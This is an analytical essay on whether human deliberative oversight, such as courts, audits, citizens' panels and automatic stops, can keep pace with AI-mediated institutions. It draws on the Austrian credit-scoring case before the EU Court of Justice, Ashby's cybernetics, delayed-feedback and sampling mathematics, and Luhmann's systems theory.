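# Can human deliberation keep a check on institutions run increasingly by AI?

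## What deliberative oversight is and what "keeping pace" means

Deliberative oversight is a check on an institution by people who exchange reasons and whose conclusions can change what the institution does. Examples include appeal tribunals and citizens' panels with power over a budget. Such bodies developed around institutions where people made the decisions, about as fast as other people could discuss them. That rough match in speed no longer holds in an AI-mediated institution, meaning an organisation or market where software makes or shapes a large share of the decisions. Doubts about public reasoning as a check are older than the software. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued from the late 1960s that no consensus steers the specialised parts of modern society. Software adds a practical difficulty, which a small Austrian case illustrates.

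### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The bureau had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data counted equally, but she could not work out from this how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna,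 which had to enforce it, refused to do so. It said the bureau had already told CK enough, although the bureau had added nothing since the ruling.

CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores produced by the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. She had reason to doubt it, because the score the bureau had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while its profiling had found her not creditworthy enough for a contract at €10 a month. The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February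 2025, more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour.

When the operator refused CK a phone contract, she had nothing to argue with, because the operator relied on the bureau and the bureau did not disclose its reasoning. The firm had already chosen the factors and weights internally. The later complaint and lawsuits concerned her right to see the reasons, and years later no court in the dispute had considered whether she should have had the contract.

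### Deliberation, oversight and legitimacy

Deliberation is communication in which people weigh preferences, values and interests and give one another reasons. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* adds that whoever imposes a decision on others owes them reasons they can understand, a condition that matters a good deal for software. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the GDPR, holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a better candidate is to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

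Oversight means watching an institution and having the power to intervene. Deliberative oversight also requires people to exchange reasons, which an engineer overseeing a system alone at a console does not do. A seminar that deliberates about a welfare agency isn't overseeing it if the participants have no power to intervene.

Legitimacy is rightful authority. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a prescriptive sense, in which legitimate power creates a duty to obey, from a descriptive one, in which the question is whether people in fact accept it. Political scientists divide the sources of legitimacy into three, and a city that uses software to allot nursery places can serve to tell them apart:

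- Input legitimacy comes from who took part. Residents elected the council that ordered the system.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from how the institution decides. The city publishes its criteria, hears objections and answers for mistakes.
- Output legitimacy comes from how well things turn out. Children get places close to home and few places stand empty.

The distinction between input and output comes from systems theory, and Fritz Scharpf applied it to the European Union. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput, meaning what happens inside the political system, arguing that earlier theory had largely left this out. Most disputes about automated decisions concern throughput.

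### How much people care about having a say

*Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment at Trento University that compared how strongly input and output legitimacy affect tax compliance. Each of the 98 participants could earn 100 units of experimental money by moving sliders on a screen, and then faced a 30% tax. Nobody audited payments or punished evasion, so the tax people paid measured their willingness to comply. The money went to public bodies from a list of ten, which ranged from the Red Cross and the local hospital, popular with almost everyone, to the army and the tax police, which few participants found acceptable.

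Four regimes determined who received the money. In the imposed regime, a random draw picked the recipient. The other three used participants' approvals. In one, the most popular body received all the money; in another, the top three split it in fixed shares; and in the last, every body received a share in proportion to its support. Participants stated how much they would pay to leave the imposed regime and how much tax they would pay under each of the four.

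Participants paid more tax when they had a say. The average was about 4.3 units under the imposed regime, 8.2 under winner-takes-all, 10.9 when the top three shared and 11.5 under proportional division. Each additional recipient that a participant found acceptable was also associated with about one more unit of tax. The two effects did not substitute for each other, so having more influence did not make up for disliking the recipients.

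Participants wanted a say mostly for practical reasons. They offered between four and five units to escape the random draw, but the offer depended on whether they approved of the bodies they expected to win. For those who did not, the estimated offer fell to about one unit, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pilot is consistent with this, since its default recipient was the Red Cross, whose popularity masked the differences between regimes. Engel later described participation as a technology for getting the outcomes one wants.

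Engel and colleagues also report a smaller effect of participation for its own sake, but part of their evidence for it is weak. Controlling for each participant's match with the likely winners left the differences between regimes exactly the same, but this control could not have changed them, because it varies only from person to person and every participant answered for every regime. Better evidence comes from a model that lets a regime's effect vary with the number of bodies a participant approved. It predicts four to five and a half extra units of tax even from someone who approved none. The sample was small (the plan had called for 134 people) and mostly students, and the stakes were a few euros. The experiment did not test throughput legitimacy.

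The link to behaviour is weaker outside the laboratory. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states*, a field study of participatory budgeting, found a lasting rise in perceived legitimacy but no overall effect on tax compliance. Supporters of the governing party paid more, while others paid less. IGC, a centre for research on economic growth, reports that views of a city council's honesty and efficiency in Sierra Leone improved most after participants saw the promised services delivered. People seem to value a voice largely for what it brings about. A consultation that cannot change an automated system would then add little to the system's legitimacy, which is one reason to define oversight as including the power to change things.

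### Three ways of falling behind

An overseer falls behind on speed when the harm is done before anyone can discuss it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) predicts that AI actors will operate much faster than human regulators can respond. The relevant measure is the response delay, the time from the start of a problem until the overseer's correction takes effect. How long is too long depends on the harm. Wrongly refusing someone emergency shelter harms them that same night, while a wrong credit score does damage until it is corrected, so a correction after a month still helps.

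Volume is a separate problem. Suppose an agency's software decides 100,000 claims a day and one reviewer can properly review 50 a day. Reviewing everything would take 2,000 reviewers. A staff of twenty would have a coverage (the share of decisions reviewed) of 1%, and coverage would stay at 1% even if every claim could wait a year.

Even with the time and the file, the overseer may be unable to follow the reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes two causes. Some models draw statistical inferences too intricate for lay people, and often experts, to follow, and some firms withhold what they know as a trade secret. CK faced the second problem, which a court can order a firm to end. The first is harder to fix. Engel thinks that experiments on inputs and outputs are effectively the only way to learn how a leading model works, but concedes that human brains are no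 more transparent, though people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that research on the inner workings of models might let people examine them more deeply than they can examine human reasoning.

Adding reviewers helps with volume, but not with a model that none of them understands. A plain explanation helps CK, but the other 99,999 files still go unreviewed. A check keeps pace if its corrections arrive in time to prevent or repair the harm, if the people who run it see enough decisions to notice what is going wrong, and if they understand what they are looking at. It does not have to match the machine decision for decision.

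### Where people can act

In case-level review, a person examines one decision, before or after it takes effect. CK's complaint led to such a review. Case-level review suits circumstances that general rules don't cover because nobody foresaw them, but it is the form of oversight most vulnerable to a high number of decisions. Review before a decision takes effect also slows the institution to the reviewer's speed, which may remove the reason for automating.

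A sample audit examines a selection of decisions to judge the whole system. The list of scores that the Vienna expert asked for would have allowed something similar, since you can tell whether a score is odd only by comparing it with others that the same rule produced. An audit can expose a pattern that no single file shows, and a few hundred well-chosen files may be enough. But the audit comes too late for most of the people in the sample, and it proves little if the institution itself chooses the files.

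In rule-level deliberation, people debate the rules that the machine then applies. One debate can govern millions of decisions, so their volume matters much less. The stakes of each debate rise in proportion, and Engel expects them to keep rising, because AI makes very specific rules practical and so shifts power from the officials who apply rules to the people who write them. Single cases can feed into debate about the rules. In March 2025, the judgment in CK's case prompted the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) to write to the trade body for financial service providers about access rights in credit scoring. The debate continued in June 2026, when, as PPC Land reported, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in a different case that the general statistics a bureau uses in its scoring are not in themselves personal data, and overturned an order to hand them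 over.

An automatic stop is a halt that a machine triggers under conditions people agreed on in advance. For instance, a credit bureau might suspend automatic refusals whenever the refusal rate doubles within a day. Only this form of oversight acts at the machine's speed. People have to do all the reasoning beforehand, so the stop catches only the kinds of trouble somebody thought to measure. People also still have to decide when to restart.

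### What a check must do

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that such a person can influence the system, knows enough about its state and the effects of intervening, acts autonomously and stays attentive, and intends to do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that intervening must also be feasible, given how often it is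 needed, how much effort it takes and the consequences of delay.

Together, these accounts yield four requirements. Overseers must find out what the institution did, judge that conduct against some standard, be able to change the outcome, and answer to those affected in terms they can follow. The last requirement comes more from deliberative theory than from engineering, and it separates deliberative oversight from competent supervision in private.

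CK's case shows how a check can fail on a single requirement. The data protection authority ruled in her favour, but the information the bureau disclosed did not match the result. The Federal Administrative Court also ruled in her favour, but its ruling changed nothing because the city declined to enforce it. An audit fails in the same way if nobody has to act on its findings. An automatic stop changes the outcome, but it involves no judgement and cannot be held to account, so it counts as part of a check only where people chose the threshold and have to defend it.

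### Whether good results are enough

A fast and accurate institution could fail this test completely, and some writers would not mind much. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that truly aligning AI systems with the public good would make oversight of their decisions less necessary and so reduce the burden that oversight places on society. Applicants, for example, have to wait while each review is done. Engel points out that traffic lights long ago replaced policemen, and that a state that cannot carry out its own rules loses support for that reason alone. Several earlier studies that Engel and colleagues review also support putting results first. In one, participants were told they had a say in whether money went to a raffle or to charity, but only their preference about the outcome explained how acceptable they found the decision. In another experiment, however, school classes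 rated decisions fairest when every classmate took part directly.

Abiri takes the opposite view, arguing that people care whether a system has the right to govern them as well as whether it works. Even a correct decision looks arbitrary to the person who receives it if it comes without reasons they can understand. Abiri's main example is social media, which greatly widened access to speech but still ran into a crisis of trust. Many critics of the platforms also thought the results were bad, however, so the example doesn't clearly separate the two concerns.

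A stronger objection is that calling results "good" often hides a choice between values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* itself warns of "values laundering", in which software settles a trade-off between groups and the answer passes for neutral calculation. Engel reports an experiment that gave four language models three dilemmas in which one death could save five people. In two of the dilemmas, Claude was very hesitant to intervene, while the other three models readily sacrificed the one. Instructions to reason differently changed Gemini's answers a good deal and Llama's hardly at all. A hospital could not use an accuracy score to choose among these models for triage, because they apply different standards of what a correct answer is.

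Even when everyone agrees on the goal, someone has to check whether the institution meets it, which takes the first two requirements, finding out and judging. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the bureau's account of CK's score was contrary to the facts, but it could not confirm this without the data, formula and comparison scores its expert had asked for.

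## From 1956: the formal limits on an overseer slower than what it oversees

Control theory sets exact limits on what an overseer can do if it has fewer options than the institution it oversees, or if it reacts late. The oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. W. Ross Ashby presented it as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player picks a row in a table, which represents a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible.

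Ashby considered tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so that giving one response to two different disturbances always produces two different results. An outcome can then appear at most once per column, and with c columns it can cover at most c rows. A table with r rows therefore leaves at least r/c different outcomes:

number of distinct outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

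If there are 1,000 possible disturbances and the regulator has 10 responses, at least 100 distinct outcomes remain, however well it chooses among them. Twenty responses would lower the minimum to 50, and holding the outcome constant would take 1,000. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Ashby also treated the regulator as a channel that can carry only so much information. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each with a million bits' worth of possible manoeuvres a day. Ten signallers, each sending 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours, bring him 576,000 bits, less than 6% of the total. Better intelligence alone would not let him counter every manoeuvre, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. An overseer with full access to an institution's files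 but few powers faces much the same limit.

The minimum number of outcomes is lower when the same response to different disturbances can produce the same outcome. If an outcome can appear up to 20 times in a column of the table, 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses may leave as few as five outcomes. Ashby allowed for this, but a popular version of the law omits it and holds that a controller must have at least as much variety as its disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the counterexample of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poison. The number of outcomes also doesn't measure their quality, since a hundred different outcomes may all be acceptable and a single one may be bad for everybody.

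Ashby stressed that no experiment could overturn the law, because it concerns only how one can arrange a table. It is less clear whether a real institution resembles such a table, and hard to say what would count as one disturbance in a credit bureau. Ashby still calculated that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to no more than one man-power, though he left the claim to be tested in the future. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such applications "more art than science". Luhmann nevertheless built a theory of society around a similar gap in complexity. For oversight, the law is most useful for asking which side of the fraction one can change.

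### Narrowing the institution or widening the overseer

An outmatched overseer can narrow what the institution may do or widen its own range of responses. In the example, either cutting the 1,000 disturbances to 100 or raising the 10 responses to 100 lowers the minimum number of outcomes to 10.

Narrowing might mean limiting a credit bureau to a short list of factors, or letting software approve applications but requiring it to pass every refusal to a person. Either rule gives up some of the benefits of automation, so there will be pressure to relax it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, expects that pressure to be unrelenting with an AI system more capable than any human institution, because the system would look like the better choice for each further task. Rost still counts limits on scope among the problems that good institutional design could probably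 solve.

Widening means giving the overseer more possible responses than yes or no. A data protection authority that can only order disclosure has one response to every fault. It would have several if it could also order a fresh decision, change a weight in the formula, award compensation or suspend the formula. Software can help an overseer sort and compare cases, but somebody then has to check how it does so.

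Disturbances are also often less varied than they look. In Ashby's example, a heated water bath meets one of three disturbances each minute: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object dropped in. Over 400 minutes these can arrive in 3⁴⁰⁰ different orders, but three responses, repeated as needed, deal with all of them. Similarly, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a day with one program faces fewer than 100,000 kinds of error, because a mistake in a rule recurs in every case to which the rule applies. One correction to the rule can fix all of those cases.

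### Whether a good overseer needs a model

Having more responses does not help an overseer who cannot tell which one fits the situation. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove how much a regulator must know. They called a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread.

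The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to two different outcomes. Shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single response and drop the rest. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called that rule a model.

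This is a weak sense of "model", since the model has only one entry if the same response is right in every state. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, although the title of the 1970 paper refers to every good regulator. Conant and Ashby had conceded this limit in their comments on the theorem. The 2025 paper offers a replacement in which every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial and depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the original theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Conant and Ashby assumed, for instance, that the states of the system occur with constant or slowly changing frequencies, but a software update can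 change those frequencies abruptly.

Reviewers therefore have to distinguish situations that call for different responses, but the theorem does not prove that they must understand the inside of a credit-scoring model. The comparison scores that the expert in CK's case asked for would have let reviewers make those distinctions.

Conant and Ashby also compared regulators that wait for an error with regulators that react to its cause. When icy air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the body responds. A regulator that waits for the error can never remove it entirely, because it acts only in response to error. Appeals have this limit, since they follow a wrong decision. Testing a scoring formula before the bureau starts to use it is closer to reacting to the cause.

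### How much delay a check can survive

Waiting for errors costs more when the correction also takes time. A simple model makes this exact. Let x(t) be the size of a problem at time t, such as the number of fraudulent accounts on a platform, and let a be the rate at which it grows if nobody intervenes. The overseer corrects with strength k, but only in proportion to the problem as it stood one response delay, τ, earlier:

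x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x′(t) is the speed at which the problem is growing or shrinking. Without delay, any correction stronger than the growth rate makes the problem die away. With delay, as Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, a correction of strength k fails once τ exceeds

arccos(a/k) ÷ √(k² − a²)

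This threshold is always below 1/a. It is close to 1/a when k is just above a, and it falls towards zero as k increases. So when a is above zero, no correction strength can stabilise the system unless aτ is below 1. This means that a problem left alone must grow less than about 2.7-fold before the correction takes effect.

If a citizens' panel's decisions take effect six months after a problem starts, the panel can contain the problem only if its growth rate, a, is below one sixth per month. A problem growing at rate a doubles in 0.693/a months, so its doubling time must be longer than about 4.2 months. A problem that doubles every three months has quadrupled by the time the first correction arrives, and no choice of k will contain it.

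Correcting more strongly does not make up for the delay. If the problem doubles every seven months, so that a is about 0.1 per month, the panel's correction strength must lie between roughly 0.1 and 0.2. With a weaker correction, the problem keeps growing. With a stronger one, the panel is still correcting hard after the problem has shrunk, because its figures are half a year old, and the problem swings back and forth by a larger amount each time.

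The model leaves out foresight, which can compensate for an overseer's delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues base the correction on a forecast of the state at the time it takes effect, accounting for earlier corrections that have yet to take effect. This requires knowing how long the delay is and how the system behaves. Forecasts of a new AI system's effects on the public are likely to be much worse than an engineer's forecast of heat spreading through a metal plate.

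Real corrections also vary in how long they take. One appeal may succeed in a week and another in a year. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves for a linear model that a feedback loop with varying delays is stable whenever one with a single delay of the same average is stable. In that model, a panel that averages six months is at least as stable as one that always takes exactly six.

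Other omissions matter more for institutions. Fraudulent accounts cannot multiply forever, and overseers rarely adjust their response in smooth proportion to a problem. They may repeal a rule, which changes the growth rate itself, or rely on an automatic stop, such as a trading halt, which cuts the delay to almost nothing. Some problems, such as a wrong credit score, don't grow at all, and in the model a gentle enough correction can then work at any delay. Stability also means only that the problem eventually shrinks, which does not undo the harm to people in the meantime. The figure of 4.2 months is best read as a warning about problems that grow faster as they get larger.

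### Why an audit need not grow with volume

The number of decisions does not appear in the delay model. It does affect coverage:

coverage = decisions reviewed by people ÷ decisions made, over the same period

If claims double at the agency in the previous section and its staff stays the same size, coverage falls from 1% to 0.5%. This weakens case-level review, because a claimant is half as likely to have a person look at the file. It affects a sample audit less, because the audit's power depends on how many files the auditors read and hardly at all on what share of the total those files are.

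Suppose a fraction p of all decisions is wrong and auditors draw n decisions at random. The chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditors must bring that figure down to 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The total number of decisions is absent from this formula, which holds as long as the total is much larger than the sample.

| Error rate | Files needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
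|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The agency's twenty reviewers, at 50 files each a day, could read 299 files in about a third of a day and 2,995 in three days. These times would be the same whether the agency decided 100,000 claims a day or ten million. If all 299 files are correct, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 files.

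The last row of the table shows that sampling is bad at finding rare errors. At 100,000 claims a day, an error rate of 0.001% wrongs one person every day, which is a lot if the error is a wrongly denied hospital treatment. To be reasonably sure of finding one case, the auditors would have to read as many files as the agency produces in three days.

Auditors can also miss clustered errors, depending on how they choose the files. Suppose a fault spoils every decision on one day in a hundred and none on the others. The overall error rate is 1%, and 299 files drawn from the whole period would probably reveal the fault. If the auditors took all 299 from one randomly chosen day, they would miss it 99 times out of 100.

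Errors that affect only a small group are similarly hard to find. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of claimants and the software wrongly refuses a tenth of them, while everyone else gets a correct decision. A random sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing nobody from the group, and auditors would need about 6,000 files to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the errors. If they sampled only from the group, 29 files would be enough, but they would have to suspect in advance that the software was failing that group and have data showing who belongs to it.

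All of this assumes that auditors can recognise errors. If they recognise only half, they need about 598 files instead of 299 at a 1% error rate, and if they recognise none, no sample is large enough. Courts, legislatures and auditors can normally fail separately, but each relies on people being able to assess what the institution did. Rost argues that these checks would start to fail together if an AI system far exceeded human understanding. That argument concerns a possible superintelligence, but a credit bureau that withholds its formula can cause a milder version of the same problem.

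Even a successful audit does little by itself for people outside the sample. At a 1% error rate, the 299 sampled files contain about three of the roughly 1,000 errors the agency makes that day. Correcting those three leaves about 997 people with wrong decisions. To help them, the agency has to find the cause, change the rule and rerun the old cases.

### Who gains when time is short

Slow bodies may also lose the power they need to correct anything. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that a faster society shifts power from legislatures to executives. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, a 2002 article by Scheuerman, sets out the steps. As technology and economic life change faster, laws and constitutions go out of date sooner, and somebody has to keep adapting them. Legislatures owe their authority to unhurried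 debate among many views, so rushing weakens the reason to trust them. Executives have a reputation for speed, and Alexander Hamilton praised government by one person for its "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". If quick responses are needed and the executive can provide them, the executive gains power.

In *Globalization and Exceptional Powers*, Scheuerman had already described legislatures losing power to executives and administrators in almost all advanced liberal countries. Showing that speed caused this shift is harder, because wars, welfare states and party discipline could also produce it. Scheuerman admitted in 2002 that only systematic empirical research could settle the question. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on democracy in a high-speed society, Van Kersbergen still finds that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision.

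Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, replies that the speed of a process has no fixed relation to a state's ability to steer it. Governments can regulate some fast-moving investment decisions, but population ageing and global warming, which develop slowly, have proved very hard to handle. Politicians also have some control over time. A mayor can promise the public urgent action and then consult widely behind the scenes.

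Saward's examples show that a problem can develop slowly and still escape control. They are less effective against the narrower claim that a correction can fail because it comes late. In the delay model, control depends on the growth rate multiplied by the response delay, so a government can fail to control a slow problem if it reacts even more slowly, and may be able to manage a fast one if it responds quickly. The model also assumes that the overseer has the power to correct the problem, which no single state has over the world's climate.

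Saward also recommends building slowness into democratic procedures, for example through formal pauses for public comment, referendums in several stages and committees shielded from outside pressure. Eagleton (2024), in *In praise of sluggish politics*, reports a similar view from the political theorist Jonathan White, who sees long-windedness as a democratic virtue and quick fixes as what technocrats and strongmen offer. Such pauses make sense when people are writing a rule that will govern millions of decisions, but they are dangerous when a faulty rule is already in force and its effects are multiplying.

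Scheuerman also had doubts about the contrast between fast executives and slow deliberation. A modern executive is a collection of competing offices, and even dictatorships can be slow at simple tasks. Deliberation was slow in Hamilton's day partly because representatives had to travel for days to meet and letters took weeks to arrive. Large numbers of people can now exchange views almost instantly, though he left open whether they can still reason carefully at that speed.

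## 1969 to 1997: Luhmann's argument that no consensus steers society's parts

Faster deliberation would achieve little if its conclusions had nowhere to take effect, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that modern society has no place where they could. *Globalization or World Society* (Luhmann, 1997) describes a society "without top and without centre" that evolves but cannot control itself. His 1969 book on procedure had already explained how courts and parliaments get people to accept decisions without agreeing with them.

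### The argument step by step

One can reconstruct the argument of the 1997 article in six steps:

1. Complexity forces selection. More happens in the world than any system can attend to, so a system can become complex only by drawing a boundary and neglecting most of what lies beyond it.
2. Modern society divides by function. Earlier societies ranked people in estates. Since the late Middle Ages, functional subsystems such as law, the economy, politics and science have gradually replaced rank as the main division.
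3. Each subsystem works by its own code, a distinction with two sides. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, the economy payment from non-payment, and science true from false. Each is also operationally closed, which means that only legal operations produce law and only payments continue the chain of payments.
4. No subsystem is the centre. Each observes the others through its own code, so nobody can plan for all of them from a neutral position.
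5. Politics is one subsystem among several. It can disturb the others, or "irritate" them in Luhmann's term, but each responds in its own way.
6. Agreement among citizens therefore has no place from which to act. Even a unanimous public would have to work through politics, which is only one of the parts.

In a society of ranks, people knew who was influential and could hope to change things by appealing to reason, reforming institutions or starting a revolution. Luhmann considered moral complaints as justified as ever, but asked "who will hear these complaints and who can react to them". He thought modern society typically harmed people through neglect more than exploitation. Someone without an identity card may also have no schooling, no regular work and no access to a court, and each exclusion is used as an excuse for the next.

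Luhmann gives two examples of the fifth step. Financial markets destroy jobs, and politicians respond by promising new ones, though they have no markets with which to provide them. Constitutional courts' decisions reshape politics, although nobody would call this process democratic.

### Codes, programmes and couplings

A code supplies two sides, and a programme determines which side applies to a case. Neither term refers to software here. In law, statutes and precedents are programmes, so a parliament that amends a statute changes what counts as illegal but keeps the distinction between legal and illegal. *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026) divides organisations' programmes into conditional ones, which have the form "if this, then that", and purposive ones, which set a goal. A credit bureau's scoring formula is conditional. Rule-level deliberation is debate about programmes,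 and the theory does not rule out people replacing one.

Luhmann came late to the idea that systems are closed. According to *A Purified Sociology of Law* (1989), he stopped describing systems mainly by their inputs and outputs and gave more weight to how they reproduce themselves, which he called autopoiesis, a term from biology. Andriychuk (2015), in *Exclusive legal positivism and legal autopoiesis*, quotes Luhmann denying that autopoiesis revives "complete self-causation in empirical isolation". *The Application of Niklas Luhmann's Theory of Autopoesis to the Analysis of the System of Law* (2001) describes law as closed in its norms but open to facts. In CK's case, the Vienna court could learn from an expert how credit scoring works, but the expert's report did not oblige the bureau to do anything until a court ruled.

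Subsystems also meet at regular points, which Luhmann called structural couplings. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) gives the example of a contract, which joins legal communication about norms to economic communication about payments. The phone contract that CK wanted would have created both a legal obligation and a payment of €10 a month.

Suppose a parliament, after a long and fair debate, requires phone operators to have a person review every automated refusal. In law, refusing someone without a review is now illegal, while in the economy the statute is a cost, say €15 per refusal. An operator can pay it, withdraw its cheapest contract, or accept every applicant on whom it expects to lose less than €15. It can also break the law. If the fine is €1,000 and the authority catches one violation in a hundred, each violation costs the operator €10 on average, which is cheaper than complying.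 This calculation leaves out the fairness that persuaded parliament, though individual managers may care about it.

In the same example, parliament could make compliance cheaper than violation by setting the fine above €1,500, if the chance of detection stayed the same. It can often anticipate how firms will respond to a price, even though it cannot make the economy respond to reasons. Keenan and Sokol describe couplings as regular and predictable, which leaves more room for steering than the word "irritate" suggests.

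### Acceptance without agreement

Luhmann's 1969 book, *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (legitimation through procedure), defines legitimacy descriptively, as a general readiness to accept decisions, within limits, before knowing what they will be. Its argument does not depend on closure.

A lawsuit shows how procedure creates that readiness. Both sides have a reason to take part because the outcome is open at the start. They accept the roles of claimant and defendant, follow the rules and narrow their quarrel to points that a court can decide. By the time the court rules, the loser has helped to produce the judgment and can expect little sympathy for carrying on the fight, but may still think the judgment wrong. In *Sicher auf Sand*, Lehmann (2025) argues that Luhmann's book is about how procedure makes defeat acceptable by preserving the losers' dignity, and rejects the common reading of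 it as a defence of technocracy.

Machura argues that Luhmann failed to show how a political system could legitimate itself without any reference to content, and proposes "legitimacy by fair procedures" instead. *Legitimation durch Verfahren – was bleibt* (the subtitle means "what remains") supports that proposal with later research. In that research, acceptance depended heavily on whether the procedure seemed fair and how officials behaved, so merely following a procedure is apparently not enough.

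The mechanism Luhmann described in 1969 works through the participation of the person who may lose. A scoring program can apply the same steps to everyone without any of them taking part. CK learned of the procedure only after it had ended, so she had played no part in it and had no reason to feel bound by the result. A firm could remedy this by adding a notice, a hearing and an appeal.

The remedy has its own danger, because a procedure can calm the losers without correcting anything. An appeals website that politely rejected every complaint might still win wide acceptance. That would be a success under the 1969 theory but worthless as deliberative oversight. A low number of protests is therefore weak evidence that a check is working.

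### Which steps could turn out to be false

The claim that systems must select is close to a truism. The claim that modern society divides mainly by function is historical, so evidence could count against it, but that evidence is hard to separate from the observer's choices. Palmieri (2026), in *The Public Spheres of Functional Systems*, relies on a 2015 literature survey that found ten subsystems on which Luhmann's followers generally agree: politics, the economy, science, law, mass media, education, health, sport, art and religion. The list leaves out love and morality. Luhmann's followers disagree about the ten subsystems' codes, programmes and functions, and Palmieri accepts that any such list could have been drawn up differently.

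The claim that society's subsystems are closed is true by definition. Suppose a company bribes a judge. A systems theorist can assign the bribe to the economy and the ruling to law, and both subsystems remain closed even though money decided the case, so no such case could refute the claim. The biologist Humberto Maturana, who developed the idea of autopoiesis with Francisco Varela, objected that people produce communications, so communications cannot produce themselves. Messner likens Luhmann's major book of 1984, *Soziale Systeme*, to Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*, because it sets out a way of posing questions and defines the basic concepts. On that reading, closure is a rule for describing society and should be judged by how useful the descriptions are. Luhmann took a similar view of theories in general. In a 1989 foreword, printed in Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito's *Unlocking Luhmann*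 (2021), he allowed that one might choose a starting point arbitrarily, but added that the demands of building a theory soon limit later choices.

The argument goes wrong where it moves from closure to the limits of politics, because "direct" can mean either carrying out the economy's operations or bringing about particular economic results. Politics cannot carry out the economy's operations by definition, since even government spending counts as payment and therefore as an economic operation. Whether a government can still bring about the economic results it wants is an empirical question. Mayntz (2005) answered the pessimists with a punchline, "Man, I've seen it done!", and then argued that political steering is difficult but can succeed under certain conditions, which researchers should study.

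Luhmann's examples show governments failing without proving that they must. Governments do have less freedom in national economic policy than they had a few decades ago. But they gave up much of that freedom by choosing to open their markets, and closure does not explain that choice.

### Steering society and checking an institution

Even if no consensus steers society as a whole, people can still check parts of it, because stopping or correcting one institution doesn't require the position above all the subsystems that steering the whole would. The Austrian court that ruled against the credit bureau acted entirely within the legal system when it declared the bureau's conduct illegal. Courts can usually count on their rulings being enforced, although this one could not.

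Luhmann also distinguished subsystems from organisations. A data protection authority can write to an organisation such as a credit bureau and demand a reply, but it cannot write to a subsystem such as the economy. The bureau takes part in several subsystems, since it earns payments, makes contracts and is subject to the law, so an overseer can approach it in more than one way. In an abstract for the Luhmann Conference's *Guiding Distinctions* (2024), Albrecht Fritzsche draws on Ashby to describe leadership in similar terms. The leader sets conditions under which control of a system becomes possible, rather than controlling its operations directly. A parliament does roughly this when it raises the fine for unreviewed refusals.

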